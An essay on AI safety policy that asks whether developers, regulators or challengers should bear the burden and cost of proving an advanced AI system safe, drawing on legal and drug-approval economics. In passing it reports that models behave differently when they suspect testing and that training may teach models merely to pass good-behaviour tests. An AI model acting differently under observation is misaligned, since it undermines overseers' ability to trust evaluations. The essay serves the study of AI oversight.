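# Who should pay to prove that an advanced AI system is safe

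## What it means to pay for proof of safety

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build AI systems that write software, do research and work on computers for hours with little supervision. These systems can also help an attacker break into a network, behave in ways their makers never intended, or be copied by a thief. So before a company releases a new system, other people may want evidence that it is safe enough. Gathering that evidence takes skilled staff, computing power and access to confidential records, and somebody has to pay for it.

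The developer could pay to prove that an advanced AI system is safe, since it built the system and expects to profit from it. A government regulator could pay on the public's behalf. Or a challenger could pay, meaning an affected person, a group or an independent researcher who disputes that the system is safe. Any of the three might hire a verifier, meaning an evaluator or auditor from outside both the developer and the regulator. Courts and the agencies that oversee medicines and chemicals have long had to settle similar questions, and economists have studied the results.

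Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. That began to change in September 2026, when leading developers promised outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the promise but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators get too few resources.

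### Four questions inside one

"Developers should have to prove that their systems are safe" sounds like a single rule. It leaves four separate matters to settle:

1. Who must persuade? This party loses if the evidence is too weak to decide the matter.
2. Who pays for the evidence at first?
3. Who chooses the verifier?
4. Who bears the cost in the end, once taxes, fees, prices and court orders have moved the money around?

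The duty to show that a system is safe, the initial payment for a study, the choice of who carries it out, and the final cost can each fall to a different party. Suppose a law obliges a developer to convince a regulator that its new model is safe enough to sell. The regulator pays for a study out of its own budget, and a panel of university scientists picks the laboratory that carries it out. The regulator then recovers the money through a levy on the developer, which passes the cost on to its customers by raising prices.

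Existing arrangements also separate who chooses the verifier from who pays for its work. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic chose METR, but METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its assessments, although developers give it access and free use of their models. METR's donors therefore pay much of the cost of checking companies far richer than they are.

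### The legal vocabulary

A dispute over a Maryland schoolboy shows what the legal terms mean. US law requires school districts to write an education plan for each disabled child. Brian Schaffer's parents thought the plan for their son was inadequate, sent him to a private school and asked the district to cover the cost. The judge at the administrative hearing held that the parents had to prove the plan was inadequate, and ruled for the district. A federal court then held that the district had to prove the plan was adequate. The hearing judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents.

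The burden of persuasion, the duty to convince the decision-maker, moved from one side to the other. Whoever carries it loses if the evidence is too weak or absent. Writing for the US Supreme Court in *Schaffer v. Weast*, Justice O'Connor (2005) distinguished it from the burden of production, the duty to present some evidence on a point. She placed the burden of persuasion on the side seeking relief, in that case the parents.

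The parents did not have to pay for all their own evidence, though. If they disagreed with the district's evaluation of their child, regulations entitled them to an independent one at public expense, and parents who won could recover their lawyers' fees. O'Connor relied on these rights to answer the complaint that schools know more than parents do, writing that the law gave parents access to "an expert with the firepower to match the opposition". She thought it fair for parents to bear the burden of persuasion when the district bore much of the cost of evidence.

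The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before a party has met its burden of persuasion. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) expresses it as a threshold, T. If the court thinks the probability of the disputed fact is above T, it finds for the plaintiff, and otherwise for the defendant. "Preponderance of the evidence" (more likely than not) and "beyond reasonable doubt" are different values of T.

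Hay and Spier show that a high T does not determine who must produce the evidence. Suppose both sides have seen a perfectly reliable videotape of an accident, the court has not, and everyone expects the plaintiff to win if nobody plays it. A careful defendant would play the tape, so if the defendant stays silent, the court can conclude that the defendant was careless. It can do so whether T is 1% or 99%, because the silence is nearly as strong evidence as the tape. The example is stylised, since few AI disputes will have such a tape, but it explains why lawmakers must decide separately how sure a regulator should be and who should bring the evidence.

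A presumption is a conclusion the decision-maker must draw unless the other side disproves it. O'Connor read the Schaffers' argument as asking, in effect, for a presumption that every education plan is invalid until the district shows otherwise. An AI law could likewise presume a new model unsafe until its developer shows that it is safe, or presume it safe until a challenger shows that it is not.

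O'Connor thought that very few school cases would be so evenly balanced that the burden of persuasion decided them. Such cases will probably be more common in AI, because the evidence is much thinner. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the science of whether humans could lose control of AI systems as "nascent" at best. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Developers report scores on tests of good behaviour, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on the tests. When honest experts can examine all the available evidence and still not know whether a system is safe, the party with the burden of persuasion loses, so lawmakers in effect decide these cases when they assign the burden.

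### What "prove" can mean here

Proving that an AI system is safe means showing that its risk is below a stated level, since nobody can prove safety the way a mathematician proves a theorem. This requires two numbers that people often confuse. The first is the level of risk that society will accept. The second is the standard of proof, which is how confident the decision-maker must be that the true risk is below that level.

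The claimed failure rate and the required level of confidence determine how many test runs someone must pay for. Suppose a developer claims that its model does some dangerous thing in fewer than one in 10,000 uses. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of one in 10,000 or higher, that chance falls below 5% after about 30,000 runs, so a tester needs about that many runs without a failure to support the claim at 95% confidence. The rule of thumb is n ≈ 3/p, so a limit of one in a million requires about three million runs.

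Even three million clean runs only cover conditions like those of the test. In August 2026, researchers at the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported that leading models behave differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. If the model could tell that it was being tested, the clean runs are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

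Verification means gathering and checking evidence on whether a system meets a stated safety requirement. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible, so no one can buy them yet.

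### What the money buys

Five kinds of work make up most of verification.

Capability tests measure what a system can do, including things that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Their costs are the best documented publicly, though most of the figures come from tests of general skill rather than danger. One pass through a common set of programming tasks costs several hundred dollars, according to *EarlyEval* (2026). Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts a single evaluation on PaperBench, in which an AI agent must reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, at about $9,500. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs covering nine models on nine sets of tasks. Further runs raised the total to about $46,000, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026).

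Those prices mostly cover one attempt at each task. In one test that Hugging Face cites, an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed eight times out of eight. A safety claim needs consistent results across repeated runs, and running the whole leaderboard eight times would cost roughly $320,000. Researchers have cut the cost of older question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 or more without changing the rankings, but for agent tests the best reduction is a factor of about 3.5.

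The leaderboard's runs cost $1.84 each on average. At that price, the 30,000 clean runs needed for the one-in-10,000 claim would cost about $55,000, and the three million needed for the one-in-a-million claim would cost about $5.5 million. Real safety tests may cost more or less per run, but the second claim would still cost a hundred times as much as the first.

In tests of safeguards, testers try to get past the protections around a model. For example, they may pose as criminals and try to coax forbidden instructions out of it. The result depends on the testers' skill, so a weak team can produce a reassuring report cheaply. In security reviews, reviewers assess whether outsiders or disloyal staff could steal the model or tamper with it. A company may guard its public product well but leave its training computers exposed, and anyone who steals a copy of the model can run it without the company's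 safeguards.

Hardly any prices for this work are public, partly because evaluators usually work under confidential contracts. Brundage and colleagues note that regulators and the public rarely see the terms of these contracts. Anyone drafting a law on who should pay is therefore partly guessing how much the work will cost.

Audits of company practice go beyond any single model to cover how the company makes decisions, what systems it uses internally and whether it follows its own safety policy. Brundage and colleagues argue that this is the level that matters, since an auditor can assess a company's flagship product correctly and still miss a riskier system that only its staff use. METR piloted this kind of audit with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 and published it as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The scope can also be very narrow. For *Review of the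 "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from Anthropic's internal report alone and called their review "relatively lightweight".

That difference in scope also affects the price. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between confirming a developer's assessment (checking that its reasoning and evidence are sound) and testing the developer's claims again using other methods. Confirmation should usually be cheaper because the developer has already done most of the work, but the checker then depends on the developer's choice of what to test.

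Computing alone can be a large expense when investigating an incident after something has gone wrong. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reported that outside researchers used an estimated $400,000 of OpenAI's services in one 2026 inquiry.

People probably cost more than computing in most of this work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team. He also said that auditors need access to staff above all, since a million documents are as useless to them as none. METR (2025) told donors that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, which gives a sense of what a team costs.

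These sums are small compared with the cost of building the systems. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went on the final training runs for its released models, and the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models it never released. METR's three lines of work together would come to 0.3% of the $5 billion. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing showed revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). A few million dollars of testing would be small next to either figure.

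A challenger may be unable to afford the same bills. Hugging Face points out that a single run of one agent test can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget. Money is also wasted on repeated tests. A developer pays for a set of tests, then a university group, an auditor and a journalist each pay to run much the same ones, because the detailed results are seldom available for the next team to use.

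### A running example

With so few real prices available, an invented case makes the comparison easier. A developer is about to release a new AI system. The question is whether anyone should carry out a thorough safety study first, and the amounts are these:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Developer's expected profit from release | $2 billion |
| Chance that the system is unsafe | 10% |
| Harm if an unsafe system is released | $10 billion |
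| Cost of the study to the developer | $20 million |
| Cost of the same study to the regulator | $60 million |
| Cost of the same study to a challenger | $120 million |

The developer can do the study for the least money because it already has the model, the records and the people who understand them. The regulator has to hire experts and learn the system. The challenger has to do that too, and probably has to fight for access first.

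Assume for now that the study always gives the right answer, and that an unsafe system then stays off the market. Without the study, the developer releases the system and society faces an expected harm of 10% × $10 billion, or $1 billion. The study removes that harm, but it also removes the profit in the one case in ten where the system turns out to be unsafe, an expected loss of 10% × $2 billion, or $0.2 billion. The study is therefore worth $0.8 billion before its cost. It is worth doing whoever pays, since the net gain after cost is $780 million if the developer pays, $740 million if the regulator does and $680 million if the challenger does.

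This calculation treats the developer's profit as the whole benefit of release. Counting what customers gain would make blocking a system more costly. Real studies also make mistakes. A study that catches only some unsafe systems is worth proportionally less, but even the challenger's expensive version is worth its cost if it catches more than 15% of them. False alarms do more damage than one might expect because the system has a 90% chance of being safe. Each percentage point added to the chance that the study judges a safe system unsafe costs $18 million in expected profit.

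Suppose the regulator agrees that there is a 10% chance the system is dangerous, and nobody has done the study. If the developer has the burden of persuasion and the standard of proof is 95% confidence that the system is safe, the developer must pay for a study or give up the release. If the standard is 80%, the developer wins without spending anything. If instead a challenger must show that the system is more likely than not to be unsafe, the challenger starts at 10% and loses unless it can find $120 million for the study.

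Picking the most expensive payer instead of the cheapest wastes $100 million, but picking one who cannot or will not pay loses up to $780 million because the study never happens.

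## Who should have to persuade: the developer, the regulator or the challenger

In the running example, the developer can do the safety study for a sixth of what the challenger would pay. That seems a good reason to make developers show that their systems are safe, instead of making challengers show that they are dangerous. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. The decision-maker depends on the two sides for its evidence.
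2. The side that loses if nobody brings evidence has a reason to bring it. The other side can save its money.
3. Whoever has the burden therefore pays for the evidence.
4. Evidence uses up money and skilled people, so if the decision will be the same either way, the cheaper route is better.
5. The developer can produce the evidence most cheaply.
6. So the developer should have the burden.

The first four steps match Hay and Spier's 1997 model of litigation. In that model, though, the conclusion depends on both the cost of the evidence and how often each side would have to produce it.

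### When both sides know the answer

Hay and Spier assume that both sides know what the evidence shows and that it is strong enough to settle the matter. They also assume that the court sees either all of the evidence or none, and that each side has enough at stake to pay to present it whenever that would win the case. They use "burden of proof" to mean the burden of production, but in their model the side with that burden loses if it produces no evidence, so it also bears the burden of persuasion.

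If the challenger has the burden of persuasion, it presents evidence only when the evidence shows that the system is unsafe. It would lose without that evidence, but it has no reason to pay to present evidence that proves the developer right. The developer presents nothing, because it wins by default if the system is safe and the evidence would only hurt it if the system is unsafe. If the developer has the burden instead, it presents the evidence when the system is safe, and the challenger presents nothing.

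The right side wins under both rules, so the only difference is the bill. Write p for the chance that the system is unsafe. The challenger should have the burden if

p × challenger's cost < (1 − p) × developer's cost.

In the running example, p is 10%. If the challenger has the burden, it would need its $120 million study one time in ten, for an expected cost of $12 million. If the developer has the burden, it would have to prove its case nine times in ten, at $20 million each time, for an expected cost of $18 million. The expected costs are equal when p × 120 = (1 − p) × 20, which gives p = 1/7, or about 14%. If p is higher than that, the developer should have the burden.

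A fairly small change in the odds can move the burden. Hay and Spier say a court should estimate p from everything it knows when it assigns the burden, and they give the example of a surgical tool left inside a patient. Careful surgeons almost never leave one behind, so finding one makes it much more likely that the surgeon was careless, and the surgeon should then have to produce evidence of care. In the running example, a warning sign only 1.5 times as likely to come from an unsafe system as from a safe one would raise p from 10% to one in seven. If the sign were three times as likely, p would rise to 25%, and the expected bill would be $30 million with the burden on the challenger and $15 million with it on the developer.

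US courts use a two-step process in employment cases. If women who lost their jobs show that their employer treated men in a similar position differently, the employer must produce evidence of a legitimate reason. An AI law could likewise require a challenger to show an initial sign of danger, and then require the developer to answer it. This might suit AI well, because one clear failure can indicate danger, whereas the developer may need tens of thousands of test runs without a failure to support a claim of safety.

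Hay and Spier also consider a court that gathers the evidence itself, much as a regulator would. A challenger who knows whether the system is safe pays only when it is unsafe. A regulator that doesn't know has to investigate every time, so in the running example it pays the full $60 million. It would cost less than the challenger only if it could do the study for under $12 million.

### When somebody has to pay to find out

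The $12 million figure depends on the challenger knowing the result before it spends anything. That may be realistic for a car accident that both drivers saw. But people need the study to find out whether a new AI system is safe, so the challenger must spend $120 million to learn the result, and the developer must spend $20 million. The developer may have a better guess at the result, but it still needs the study to satisfy a regulator.

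| Who has the burden | Expected cost if that side already knows the answer | Cost if it must do the study to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $18 million | $20 million |
| Regulator | $6 million | $60 million |
| Challenger | $12 million | $120 million |

The regulator would spend $6 million if it already knew which systems were unsafe and had to present evidence only against those. When someone has to pay to find out, the probability that a system is unsafe no longer reduces anyone's costs, and the developer is by far the cheapest choice.

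The challenger may also decide not to look. In a companion article, Hay, in *Allocating the Burden of Proof*, drops the assumption that the parties know what the evidence shows. A party with the burden then gathers evidence only if

estimated chance of success × amount at stake > cost of the evidence.

The developer passes this test easily, since 90% of $2 billion is far more than $20 million. The challenger has only a 10% chance of success, so it needs more than $1.2 billion at stake before a $120 million study is worth paying for. Someone who would lose $100,000 if the system proved unsafe would be spending $120 million for an expected gain of $10,000. More than 12,000 such people would have to act together for their combined expected gain to exceed the cost of the study, even though the study is worth $800 million to society before subtracting its cost.

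When the challenger stays out, nobody spends anything on evidence, and the developer releases the system unexamined. Hay adds the cost of wrong decisions to the cost of evidence, because counting legal costs alone would make this look like the best result. The total cost to society is then $20 million if the developer bears the burden and $800 million if it falls on a challenger who cannot afford to investigate.

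Courts usually put the burden on the person who sues. The traditional reason is that courts are expensive and nobody should use them without good cause. Hay points out that a lawsuit is also caused by the defendant, who could have avoided it by giving the plaintiff what she wanted. The traditional reason is just as unhelpful for AI, because the challenger is asking the state to step in but the developer is introducing something new.

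Hay finds a better reason in out-of-court settlements. A defendant who would have to spend $25 proving that a claim is worthless would rather pay the plaintiff less than $25 to drop it, so people have a reason to bring worthless claims. If any member of the public could demand that an AI developer prove its system safe, a challenger with no real concern might ask for up to $20 million to drop the demand. A duty to satisfy a regulator before every release avoids this, because no private person can release the developer from that duty in exchange for money.

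Hay lists four grounds that could justify putting the burden on the defendant: the plaintiff is probably right on what the court already knows, or, compared with the defendant, faces higher costs, has more at stake, or would suffer a worse injustice from a mistake. In the running example, the challenger is probably wrong, since the system is 90% likely to be safe. But its costs are six times the developer's, and wrongly releasing an unsafe system does a net $8 billion of damage, while wrongly blocking a safe one loses $2 billion. The stakes are less clear, because the public as a whole has more to lose than the developer has to gain, but any one challenger probably has much less. On balance, these grounds favour putting the burden on the developer, mainly because of the gap in costs.

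### What the burden does to conduct

Who bears the burden of proof might also affect how carefully developers build their next system. Under Hay and Spier's assumptions it makes no difference, because a careless defendant loses either way, which is reason enough to take care.

Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, weakens the case for putting the burden on developers. He finds that when a dispute is about one side's conduct, that side has the strongest incentive to behave well if the other side has the burden of proof. Existing law mostly follows this pattern. An injured plaintiff must prove that the defendant was negligent, but the defendant must prove that the plaintiff was negligent too.

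In the running example, putting the burden on the challenger gives the developer a weak incentive to make its system safe, because the incentive depends on the challenger having enough money to investigate. If the developer has the burden and knows its system is safe, it earns $2 billion minus the $20 million study, or $1.98 billion. If it knows its system is unsafe, it earns nothing, so making the system safe is worth $1.98 billion to it. If the challenger has the burden, a safe system earns the full $2 billion, and an unsafe one still earns nothing, provided the challenger proves the danger. The reward for safety is then about 1% larger. But if the challenger cannot afford to investigate, safe and unsafe systems both earn $2 billion, and the reward disappears.

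Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, judges proof rules mainly by how they affect people's behavior. He asks how strong the evidence must be and leaves aside who must bring it. When courts punish people for past acts, accepting weaker evidence deters more people from causing harm. It also discourages more people from harmless acts because they fear being punished by mistake, which Kaplow calls chilling. The best standard balances deterrence against chilling, and has almost nothing to do with whether a particular defendant is more likely than not to be guilty.

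Kaplow thinks fairly weak evidence should be enough when a harm is extreme and easy to deter, and few useful activities would suffer. He thinks courts should demand very strong evidence when the harm is small and hard to deter, and the rule would discourage a lot of useful activity. A stricter standard may even cause more innocent people to lose in court, because it can encourage so many more people to do harmless things that more of them end up there.

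Assigning the burden to whoever has the cheapest evidence saves little compared with the cost of a wrong decision. When the developer and the challenger both knew whether the system was safe, the choice between them changed the expected bill by $6 million. A rule that deterred the release of one safe $2 billion system, or let one dangerous system through, would cost hundreds of times that much.

Permission to release a new AI system is a special case, however, because the regulator is deciding what may happen next. Kaplow treats licences, drug approvals and mergers separately for this reason. Here the chance that this particular system is dangerous does matter, along with the size of the harm and the benefit. Blocking a system is worthwhile if

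p × (harm − benefit) > (1 − p) × benefit,

which simplifies to p × harm > benefit. With a harm of $10 billion and a benefit of $2 billion, the break-even point is p = 20%. The developer should then have to show with 80% confidence that its system is safe. If customers would gain another $3 billion from the release, the break-even point rises to 50%. Kaplow makes the same point with driving tests: an examiner should want to be much surer about someone who will carry hazardous substances than about an ordinary driver.

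An 80% standard would let the developer release the system in the running example without a study, although doing the study first is better for society. A standard that leads to the best decision on today's evidence may give the developer no reason to look for better evidence. A regulator could raise the standard to 95% to force a study, or keep it at 80% and order the study directly. Ordering it directly is safer if there is any doubt that the study is possible, because if it proved impossible, the 95% standard would block a release whose expected benefits exceed its expected harm by $1 billion.

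Kaplow adds that approval rules influence what people attempt. Companies decide whether to invest in a new drug partly based on its chances of approval. An AI developer that expects to have to prove safety might design its system to be easier to check, or might drop a useful product because proof would be too expensive. A full calculation would include both effects.

### Safety cases

A developer that bears the burden often has to make a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some AI policy writers use the term "affirmative safety" for the general approach of requiring developers to show that risk is low enough before they go ahead. Safety cases spread through energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question whether following fixed design rules was enough. Operators of nuclear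 plants and offshore installations may now need a regulator to approve their safety case before they can get a licence.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers of the most capable AI systems could argue that those systems are safe. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe. The developer states the conditions of use the case covers, the level of safety it claims, and the argument and evidence for that claim. In one sketch, a system poses an unacceptable risk if it has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Testing directly whether the risk is below that threshold would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event, by the rule of thumb n ≈ 3/p, where p is the yearly chance and n is the number of years. The developer therefore has to rely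 on an argument about why the event is unlikely, with tests supporting parts of it.

Buhl and colleagues compare safety cases with detailed rules that tell developers exactly what to do. They think that safety cases are the better choice under these conditions:

- experts cannot say which precise precautions would make a system safe enough;
- rules are hard to change once they are in force;
- developers know much more than regulators;
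- the activity could do great harm;
- the duty covers only a few companies, and they can afford the cost.

They conclude that the AI industry broadly fits this description. They are least sure about the danger, and call high risk only "possible" because experts disagree. Their comparison doesn't directly settle whether developers or challengers should have the burden, but its point about knowledge closely resembles the cheapest-evidence argument.

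*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to split the work between developer and regulator. It assumes that regulators, with their limited expertise and information, are better at judging whether a company's precautions are adequate than at writing detailed rules. It also assumes that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, so it calls for regulators and outside parties to watch closely how developers comply. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also recommends affirmative safety, with companies, governments and others agreeing on the risk limits that developers would have to meet.

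Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in the fields that already use them, although most practitioners think they do. Critics say that they can create false confidence. A safety case may also be long, technical and partly secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to check than a public rule. The choice of reviewer matters because the developer's staff will look for reasons to believe that their system is safe. Buhl and colleagues mention the option of having an outside party write a "risk case" attacking the developer's argument. A challenger could do this without repeating the whole study, because it would only need to find the weak steps.

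### Is the burden a ban?

Critics of keeping an advanced AI system off the market until someone proves it safe object that nobody can yet do so, which makes the rule a ban in effect. If officials accept weaker proof to avoid a ban, the result might be no better. They could end up with thousands of pages of paperwork that only the largest companies can afford to produce, or with proof of a narrow property that has little to do with the danger.

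Buhl and colleagues accept much of this. In 2024 they thought developers could reasonably argue that the systems of the day were safe because they were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They expected that argument to fail as capabilities grew, and leading models have become far more capable since. Once it failed, developers would have to show that safeguards will hold or that the model will not misuse its abilities, and Buhl and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how to do this reliably.

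The objection seriously weakens the cheapest-evidence argument, which assumes that the evidence exists and that somebody can afford it. If no developer could prove its system safe, one developer's failure to do so reveals nothing, unlike the defendant's decision to withhold the videotape in Hay and Spier's accident example. Putting the burden on the developer then produces no new evidence and only decides what happens in the meantime.

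Supporters of the burden have three main replies, and they suit different systems.

Graded thresholds are one way to ask for less than certainty. Buhl and colleagues describe a common arrangement in other industries with three bands of risk. The activity is prohibited in the top band, the operator must take every reasonable precaution in the middle band, and nothing more is required in the bottom band. Raman and colleagues argue for "good, not perfect" limits, with a margin of safety to allow for poor data. Such thresholds address the objection that the rule demands the impossible, but they do less to address the worry that the proof will be too narrow. Regulators find it easier to measure what a model can do than how much risk it poses, so early limits will probably rely on capability tests, and a system could pass them all and still be dangerous in a way that nobody tested.

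A regulator could also give provisional permission. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a safety case might cover only particular applications, or expire after a set period, such as two years. Suppose that releasing the system in the running example to a small group of vetted businesses would earn $400 million and could do at most $1 billion of harm. The break-even chance of danger would rise from 20% to 40%, so the developer could justify this release with much weaker evidence. Buhl and colleagues also suggest an even gentler first step, which is to require developers to submit safety cases while regulators still have no power to block a release. This would give regulators practice, but it would not let them stop a dangerous system.

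The last reply is that a halt is sometimes the right result. Buhl and colleagues argue that developers should not deploy sufficiently advanced systems until they can make an adequate case for them. On this view, the rule should stand and the system should wait for the missing science. Kaplow's test for licences helps show when this is right. With the original figures, blocking the system because nobody can study it would cost society an expected $1 billion. If the possible harm were $100 billion instead of $10 billion, a 10% chance of danger would mean an expected harm of $10 billion against a profit of $2 billion, and even a 3% chance would justify the halt. So the reply is strong for systems that could cause a catastrophe, but weak for ordinary products whose worst failures are limited.

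The choice of default also affects whether anyone learns how to prove safety. A developer that cannot reach a $2 billion market without proof has a strong reason to pay for research into safeguards and better tests. If it can release the system anyway, it has much less reason to fund that research, and a challenger with little money cannot do it instead. But a market that large also gives the developer a reason to lobby for an easier test, so placing the burden on the developer will produce better science only if the regulator can resist that pressure.

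## How the choice of payer changes what is found out and disclosed

In the running example, the study gives the right answer whoever pays for it, but real studies sometimes pass an unsafe system. Developers also decide whether to apply for approval, how much to test and what to publish, often knowing things about their systems that nobody else does. Who pays affects each of these decisions, and therefore how much everyone else learns.

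### Paying as a screen

A developer that knows its system is unsafe may not bother to apply for approval if it has to pay for the test. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, models drug approval this way. The regulator announces a test in advance and commits to approving any product that passes. The developer knows how good its product is, but the regulator doesn't. The developer pays for the test before seeing the result and gets nothing back if the product fails. It therefore applies if

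chance of passing × profit from approval > cost of the test.

A test's wrong-pass rate is the chance that a bad product passes. The regulator can deter developers from submitting bad products by keeping this rate at or below the cost of the test divided by the profit from passing. In the running example, the limit is $20 million ÷ $2 billion, or 1%. At that rate, the developer of an unsafe system would pay $20 million for a chance of profit worth $20 million on average. At 5%, that chance would be worth $100 million, so the developer would apply.

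Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, calculates the highest false-positive rate that would still deter companies from running final-stage trials of drugs they know to be ineffective. With an average trial cost of $119.2 million and an average profit of about $802 million, that rate is 14.9%. For drugs in the top tenth by sales, which earn about 5.5 times as much, it is 2.7%. A single test with the conventional 5% error rate would therefore deter such trials for an average drug, but not for one in the top tenth.

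Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, show that a company can expect to profit from testing a useless drug if approval is worth enough. They imagine a $10 million trial that passes 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug expects to lose $5 million by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million. If companies then tested 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would be useless.

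Bates and colleagues also compare simplified versions of US drug rules, assuming trials cost $50 million. Requiring two successful trials deters companies from submitting a placebo unless approval is worth about $100 billion. If one success in two trials were enough, a company could expect to make $444 million by submitting a placebo with a potential profit of $10 billion. They describe that rule as looser than usual practice, though US regulators approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one.

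In the running example, the limit changes a good deal with the terms of payment:

| Arrangement | Highest wrong-pass rate that still deters a bluff |
|---|---|
| Developer pays $20 million | 1% |
| Developer pays $20 million, but would earn $20 billion | 0.1% |
| Test costs the developer only $1 million | 0.05% |
| Public pays half of the $20 million in advance | 0.5% |
| Public pays all of it in advance | 0% |
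| Public refunds all of it, but only after a pass | 0.99% |
| Developer can hide failures and retry for $1 million | about 0.05% |

When the public pays the full cost in advance, a bluffing developer loses nothing by applying, so only a test that never makes mistakes would deter it. The strength of this objection to public funding depends on how many unsafe systems developers would submit. If 10% of systems are unsafe and the test wrongly passes 1% of those, one in 1,000 reviewed systems is unsafe but passes. The expected harm is then $10 million per system, compared with $1 billion without testing.

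*Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) justifies the strict limit by assuming an almost unlimited supply of bad proposals. A regulator that expects a mix of good and bad proposals should tolerate a somewhat higher wrong-pass rate, because an easier test also lets more good proposals through. Only a few companies can build the most advanced AI systems, so the screen matters less for them. It would matter much more for a scheme that approved thousands of products built on those systems, since almost anyone could submit one.

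Public money can also preserve the screen if the developer receives it only after approval. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a regulator that pays part of the developer's testing costs on that condition. Because a bluffer usually fails and so gets no refund, even a full refund lowers the limit only from 1% to 0.99%. In simulations based on antibiotics, combining such subsidies with staged trials raised the benefit to society by more than 35% over ordinary one-off trials.

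A refund like this would help small developers most, because the screen can keep out their good products too. A small company that expects a $25 million profit needs an 80% chance of passing before a $20 million study is worth paying for. With a refund after a pass, it needs only 44%. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) also lets the developer choose the size of its trial, and finds that a developer with a substandard product picks the smallest trial allowed, which costs least and gives it the best chance of passing by luck. So a regulator that wants developers to pay for their own studies should also set a minimum trial size.

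### Trying again until the test comes out right

Retrying doesn't defeat the screen if every attempt costs the full amount. With a 1% wrong-pass rate, the developer of an unsafe system would need 100 attempts on average, which at $20 million each would use up the whole $2 billion profit. But an AI developer that has already built the test may be able to rerun it for far less. If each rerun costs $1 million, 100 attempts cost $119 million, and the developer can publish the one that passed.

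Drug regulators limit this by making companies register many clinical trials, with the main outcomes and the planned number of patients. An AI regulator could likewise require developers to file a test plan before they start and to report every run. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2026) assume such a system works and ask how strict each test should be when a developer openly runs several. The answer depends on how much each extra test adds to the cost. If one $20 million study could win ten separate approvals worth $2 billion each, the wrong-pass rate for each should fall from 1% to 0.1%. If each approval needed its own $20 million study, the rate could stay at 1%. Drug trials fall between these two cases, and Viviano and colleagues calculate that a 5% limit for one test should become 3.2% for each of two tests and 2.6% for each of three.

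Developers might also watch the results come in and stop testing when they look favourable. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, deal with this by using a running score. The score starts at 1, and each new result raises or lowers it under rules which ensure that an unsafe system's score doesn't grow on average. An unsafe system then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the test goes on, so a regulator can require a score of 100 and let the developer choose when to stop. The regulator still has to make sure that every result counts towards the score.

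The same method works for a staged release. Suppose the developer may earn $400 million from vetted customers once the score reaches 40, and the remaining $1.6 billion from everyone else once it reaches 160. If the system is unsafe, the developer has at most a 1 in 40 chance of earning the $400 million and at most a 1 in 160 chance of earning the rest. Each chance is worth at most $10 million on average, so together they don't exceed the $20 million cost of the study.

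All of this deters only developers that already know their systems are unsafe. A developer that shares the public's 10% estimate will apply anyway, because it will probably pass, and the danger then has to be detected in the study. Tetenov shows that the screen can still work on unsure developers under some conditions, but also gives a case in which it fails. In that case, a developer thinks its product is 90% likely to be bad, but would earn ten times as much from a good product as from a mediocre one. It pays for the test in the hope of earning that much, even though the attempt is, on average, a loss for society. An AI developer that expects to dominate its market if everything goes well could be in a similar position.

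### Reading silence as bad news

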